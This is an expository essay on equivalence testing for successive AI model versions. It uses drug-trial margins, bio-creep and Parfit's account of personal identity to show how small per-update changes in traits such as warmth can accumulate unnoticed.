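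But an upper limit doesn't establish whether 2.8 points is small, and a developer who never committed to a margin can always call it small. Koobs and Koning want regulators to stop demanding results against a fixed margin unless their own loss depends on it. That would remove a useful constraint on a developer vouching for its own new version. It is better to report both the result against a justified, prespecified margin and the data-dependent margin.

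Drug regulators let sponsors narrow a margin after seeing the result, but not widen it. Campbell and Gustafson quote a European drugs committee's 2001 advice about a trial with limits of 0.80 and 1.25 for the ratio of two products. A sponsor whose interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15 may claim that narrower range, but one whose interval runs from 0.75 to 1.20 may not move the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson worry that this encourages sponsors to register the widest margin they can and shrink it later.

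The FDA refused to approve the anticoagulant ximelagatran even though its two trials met their prespecified margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and clots. The agency's advisers judged that margin too generous, and the refusal was partly due to concerns about liver damage. By contrast, the FDA's statistical reviewer found an inhaled insulin, Afrezza, non-inferior to its comparator although the sponsor had set no non-inferiority margin. The reviewer used the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 points of HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar), and the interval reached only 0.3.

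A margin applied after the results are known can be sound if it comes from a source other than those results. For the same reason, the companion app's maker can fairly compare its own two-point limit with a published figure of 2.8.

### How studies reported margins in 2026

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* tests whether models can tell that someone has altered their internal activations, and reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. It measures detection by AUROC, the chance that an altered run gets a higher detection score than an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and the models scored about 50.07%. Their advantage over guessing is below 0.11 percentage points at the 5% error level, 0.125 at 1% and 0.15 at 0.01%. An advantage of 0.1 points means ordering one more pair correctly in every thousand, so few readers could object that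 these margins are too wide.

But these limits cover only sampling noise. The study dropped pairs in which a model's answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as non-detections moves d′, another measure of discrimination, from +0.004 to −0.122. If AUROC moved in proportion, it would fall by about two points, far more than any of the quoted limits. A data-dependent margin can therefore be very tight and still depend on a scoring decision, so the evaluator should recalculate it under each reasonable scoring rule.

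*Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* reports both kinds of margin: the five-point one fixed in advance and, for each comparison, the smallest whole-number margin at which it would pass. Applying the three-sided rule at ±5 adds the last column:

| Comparison | Difference (90% interval) | Smallest passing margin | Verdict at ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat with the new method, against GPT-5.2 | +0.8 (−2.0 to +3.6) | 4 | Equivalent |
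| GPT-5.3-chat with the new method, against Opus 4.6 | −3.5 (−6.4 to −0.5) | 7 | Inconclusive |
| Best GPT-4.1 setup, against GPT-5.2 | −8.4 (−11.8 to −4.9) | 12 | Inconclusive |
| Best GPT-4.1 setup, against Opus 4.6 | −12.6 (−15.9 to −9.3) | Over 15 | Meaningfully lower |

The paper's description of the second result as near-parity is generous, because the result is inconclusive. The paper also describes the test as one that "rejects" GPT-4.1, but against GPT-5.2 the test only failed to show equivalence, and the gap could be just under five points. The table includes the intervals, so readers can correct both descriptions.

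Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, compare two ways of building a steering vector for models that use software tools. One uses the original model's behaviour to label examples, and the other uses a compressed copy's behaviour. After the results were in, a reviewer suggested an equivalence margin of ±7 percentage points. The researchers applied it but labelled the analysis exploratory, and said that nobody had independently established that a seven-point difference was negligible. They used 98% intervals to allow for five comparisons. All five intervals fell inside the margin, and the limit farthest from zero was −5.47 points.

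That labelling is exemplary, and the intervals show why it was needed. In Ministral 3 8B, one of the models, steering changed the rate of unsafe actions by only about six or seven points in total. With a margin of seven points, a vector that did nothing could therefore count as equivalent to one that worked. Ministral's intervals support much tighter margins, of 3.4 points in one setting and 1.1 in the other. The paper's conclusion is worded less carefully. It gives the difference between the methods as "at most 1.8" points, but 1.8 is the largest of the estimates, and the data are consistent with a difference of up to about 5.5.

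### What a report must state

A clear report of the warmth result might read: "On 400 prompts, the new version scored 1.6 points lower for warmth (90% interval −2.8 to −0.4). This is within the three-point margin we registered before testing. The data would support any margin above 2.8 points." For others to check such a claim, the report also needs:

- the exact versions, configurations and test dates
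- the prompts, or how the evaluator sampled them, with the number of separate questions, wordings and repeats
- how the evaluator scored the trait, including refusals to answer, unreadable answers and missing data
- the margin in the trait's own units, the reason for it, who chose it, and whether they had seen any results
- the estimate, standard error and both ends of the interval, with the error level and the method used to calculate them
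- the verdict on every trait tested, including those that failed or were inconclusive
- the results of null tests and positive controls
- every change to the plan, with its date
- the score for each prompt under each version, so that readers can apply their own margins

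## Equivalence across a long line of versions

An equivalence test compares two versions, but developers keep releasing new ones. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, as Guo (2026) notes in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*. At that pace, ten updates take about a year and a half. Each of the ten can pass an equivalence test against the version before it while the measured trait ends up far from where it started.

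### Ten passes and a ten-point drop

Equivalence within a margin is not transitive, so version C may not be equivalent to A even if B is equivalent to A and C to B. If an assistant's warmth falls by one point with each of ten updates and the margin is ±3, every version is well within the margin of its predecessor, but the last is ten points colder than the first. The margin would allow a total drop of almost thirty points. Ratio margins multiply instead of adding, so limits of 0.8 to 1.25 on each of ten updates would allow a misalignment rate of 0.4% to rise to 3.7%.

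Larger samples make this kind of drift easier to miss because a version can pass with a measured difference closer to the margin. If the per-prompt differences have a standard deviation of 15 and the evaluator uses 400 new prompts for each comparison, a one-point drop passes 85% of the time, and all ten drops pass about 19% of the time. With 1,600 prompts, all ten almost always pass.

*The transitivity of bioequivalence testing* (1996) found the same pattern for drugs, whose makers often change the formulation several times during development. When the true differences were small or zero, a formulation two or three steps from the original was probably still equivalent to it, but one six steps away might not be. Confidence in that equivalence fell with more steps and with more powerful individual studies.

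Changes in opposite directions partly cancel. If each update is equally likely to raise or lower warmth by one point, only about a third of version lines will be four or more points from their starting value after ten updates.

Guo's data show a real line of versions. Guo had 20 models review the same 24 submissions to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, and recorded how often each gave a rating on the "accept" side of the scale:

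| Version | Share rated "accept" | Change from predecessor | Change from Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 82% | | |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% | −36 points | −36 points |
| Opus 4.8 | 54% | +8 points | −28 points |
| Opus 5 | 17% | −37 points | −65 points |
| Opus 5.5 | 12% | −5 points | −70 points |

Two large steps account for the whole decline, so comparing each version with its predecessor would have revealed it. The small steps are too uncertain to interpret because there are so few papers that each is worth about four points. Other studies don't settle whether slow drift is common either. Kaplan cites several that follow models across releases, including one on moral values in versions of 14 models, but none states how small a change it could have detected.

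### Bio-creep in drug trials

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the current standard, and then becomes the standard itself, a series of small losses in effectiveness could end with a drug that has no effect.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. Each chain began with a trial against placebo, in which the true rate of bad outcomes was 1.5 times as high on placebo as on the drug. Ten non-inferiority trials followed. A new drug had to keep at least half of the standard drug's effect, and the approved drug with the highest estimated effect became the comparator for the next trial. Everson-Stewart and Emerson counted a drug as ineffective if the ratio was 1.10 or less and as harmful if it was below 1. These are the highest rates they found under each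 condition:

| Condition | Chains that approved an ineffective drug | Chains that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug's effect stays constant | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies randomly between trials | 13.3% | 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 16.3% | 4.9% |
| The share falls, and the analysis ignores uncertainty about the standard drug's effect | 48% | 36% |

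They conclude that bio-creep is rare if the constancy assumption holds and the analysis is sound. When the share of patients who could benefit was falling, up to 10.2% of chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, even when the trials recorded five times as many outcomes. In the setting they examined most closely, the chains that led to such an approval had usually started with an overestimate of the first drug's effect, and the first ineffective drug typically appeared around the ninth trial.

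The low rates in the first row give little reassurance about model versions, because the simulated trials had two protections that a comparison with the predecessor lacks. The simulations included a running estimate of each drug's advantage over placebo, with its growing uncertainty. A worse drug also didn't automatically become the next comparator, whereas a new model version usually replaces the old one whether or not it is better.

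New versions also tend to build on their predecessors. In most of the simulations, the new drugs' average effect didn't depend on the current standard. Everson-Stewart and Emerson also tried setting that average slightly below the current standard's effect, in a scenario where the share of patients who could benefit was falling. The proportion of chains that approved an ineffective drug then rose from zero to 23%, even with the correct analysis.

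An insensitive measure adds to the drift. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly accepting an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. Each wrong acceptance then lowers the standard for the next trial. Similarly, if a judge model shrank every difference by 30%, warmth could fall by almost 4.3 points per update and still pass a three-point margin.

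### A fixed reference version

The simplest remedy is to compare every version with the first one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the original drug's placebo-controlled trials. In the ten-update case, the version after the third update is exactly three points colder than the original, so it and every later version should fail.

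Two versions that both pass could still differ from each other by almost six points, if one is near +3 and the other near −3. Generic drugs raise the same concern. Regulators compare each one with the original product, but *Investigation into the interchangeability of generic formulations* points out that they don't require comparisons between generics. *Generic-reference and generic-generic bioequivalence* tested three generics of each of 14 drugs. All but one of the 42 pairs of generics showed equivalence in the total amount of drug absorbed, but two-thirds failed to show it in early absorption, which the usual approval tests don't measure. Likewise, comparing AI versions with a fixed reference limits drift only in the traits that the evaluator tests.

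A fixed reference also handles intended changes poorly. If the developer makes the fifth update four points cooler because users found the assistant gushing, that version and all its successors will fail the test, even if nothing else changes. The first version may also be a poor standard. Human reviewers gave "accept" ratings in 31% of their reviews of Guo's papers, so all four later versions of Opus were closer to the human rate than Opus 4.6 was.

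The reference version may also disappear or change. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) describes providers shutting down a model or redirecting its users to another one. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a Claude model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in none of the later runs at the same low reasoning setting. The model's provider says it doesn't update the weights or configuration behind an existing name.

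An evaluator who no longer has the reference version can add up the differences measured at each update, but the errors accumulate. With a standard error of 0.75 points per update and new prompts each time, the total after ten updates has a standard error of 2.4 points. If all the weights are still available, the evaluator can instead run every version on the same prompts. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* applies this approach to treatment length, testing all the candidate lengths in one trial instead of repeatedly shortening the standard treatment.

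### Dividing a total allowance

The evaluator can instead set a limit for the whole line of versions and divide it among the updates. A limit of three points over ten updates allows each update 0.3 points, so the first one-point drop should fail the test.

This controls the error rate for the whole line without a correction for multiple tests. If the last version is at least three points from the first, at least one of the ten updates must have moved the trait by 0.3 points or more. That update has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that all ten pass is also at most 5%.

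A margin one-tenth as wide requires 100 times as many prompts, or about 21,400 per update instead of 214. The method also assumes the worst case, in which every change goes in the same direction, so it rejects versions whose changes would have cancelled out.

Intended changes use up the allowance quickly. A planned drop of two points leaves one point for the other nine updates, or 0.11 points each. Testing against a margin that small would take about 156,000 prompts per update. A planned drop of four points exceeds the three-point allowance.

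### Testing against both

A third option is to require each version to be within three points of its predecessor and within a wider limit, such as six points, of the first version. The first limit catches sudden changes, and the second catches slow drift. In the ten-update case, the sixth update should fail.

| Rule for each update | First update that should fail | Limit on the difference between the first and last versions | Limit on the difference between neighbouring versions | Prompts per update |
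|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±3 against the predecessor | None | 30 points | 3 points | 214 |
| ±3 against the first version | Third | 3 points | 6 points | 214 |
| ±0.3 against the predecessor | First | 3 points | 0.3 points | 21,400 |
| ±3 against the predecessor and ±6 against the first version | Sixth | 6 points | 3 points | 214 |

The prompt counts give 80% power if the trait hasn't changed. Testing against both takes answers from three versions instead of two, and the evaluator has to justify two margins. For most lines of versions this is worth the extra work, because neither comparison alone limits both kinds of change as tightly.

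A planned four-point drop would also fail this rule, but the evaluator can adjust the test to allow for it. The developer must register the size of the intended change before seeing any results, because otherwise it could call any drift intentional. The new version then has to be within three points of a target four points below its predecessor, and the target for the comparison with the first version also moves down by four. Unplanned drift still counts against the six-point limit. If the evaluator instead made the new version the reference, the earlier drift would no longer count.

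### Parfit on connectedness and continuity

The philosopher Derek Parfit drew a similar distinction for people. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) defines psychological connectedness as direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. An adult may remember little of a day twenty years ago but, on each day since, have remembered much of the day before. Parfit (1973) compares continuity to being related, which does not come in degrees, and connectedness to being closely related.

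Parfit argues that strong connectedness can't be what makes someone the same person over time, because identity is transitive and strong connectedness isn't. Continuity is transitive, but it can hold even after everything distinctive about a person is lost. Parfit imagines people who reproduce by dividing, beginning with Eve. The fiftieth in the line, Quinquagesima, is continuous with Eve but may share none of the memories, aims or character traits that set Eve apart.

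Comparing each version with its predecessor tests for continuity, which requires each successive pair of versions to be close. Comparing it with a fixed reference is closer to testing connectedness, because it measures how much of the original character remains. Either test can pass when the other fails. If warmth falls by ten points in one update and recovers in the next, the final version matches the first even though each update failed the comparison with its predecessor. Dividing an allowance across the updates still compares only successive versions, but with margins tight enough to keep the last version close to the first as well. Testing against both the predecessor and the fixed reference checks continuity and connectedness separately.

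Parfit thinks that both connectedness and continuity matter. Most people would regret losing all their memories, or ceasing to love the people they love now, even if the change left continuity intact. But he would welcome some losses of connectedness, such as hypnosis that removed laziness and a fear of flying. That supports treating intended changes separately, since the size of a change between versions doesn't show whether it was an improvement.

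### Is half a better threshold?

Parfit says that connections are strong enough if they number at least half of those that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Like an equivalence margin, this threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. Parfit gives no reason for choosing half rather than 40% or 60%, and concedes that nobody can plausibly define exactly how much is enough. He adds in a note that there are many ways to count connections, and that distinctive ones should count for more than ones like remembering how to speak English.

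The threshold is therefore less well justified than a margin based on the harm from extra errors, and more like a conventional effect size. It also has no obvious counterpart for models. Requiring half the usual similarity between successive versions would favour developers whose updates are erratic, as would any margin based on past updates.

But Parfit's argument doesn't depend on the exact number. He compares borderline cases of identity to asking whether a few grains of sand make a heap. People can decide that ten grains are a heap and nine are not, but they learn nothing new about the sand by doing so. An operator, however, has to either replace a version or keep it, and so needs a reason for drawing the line in a particular place.

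### Why neither test settles identity

Parfit distinguishes being exactly alike from being one and the same thing. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike without being the same ball, and a white ball is still the same ball after someone paints it red. An equivalence test measures only likeness, so two models that different companies trained separately could pass it, and a single model could fail it after a deliberate change of tone.

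Parfit's psychological criterion of identity requires that continuity have the right kind of cause and that no one else be continuous with the same earlier person. Trait scores provide no evidence about either condition. A developer could fine-tune one version into two successors, one for office work and one for companionship, and both might pass an equivalence test against the original. They can't both be the same individual as the original, because they are two separate models.

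People who apply Parfit's criterion to models would also have to decide which kinds of cause count. Parfit describes a narrow form that requires the normal cause, which for people includes the survival of the brain, and a wider form that accepts any cause. Training a new model version from its predecessor's weights might satisfy the wider form but not the narrow one, and an equivalence test would give the same result whichever form is used.
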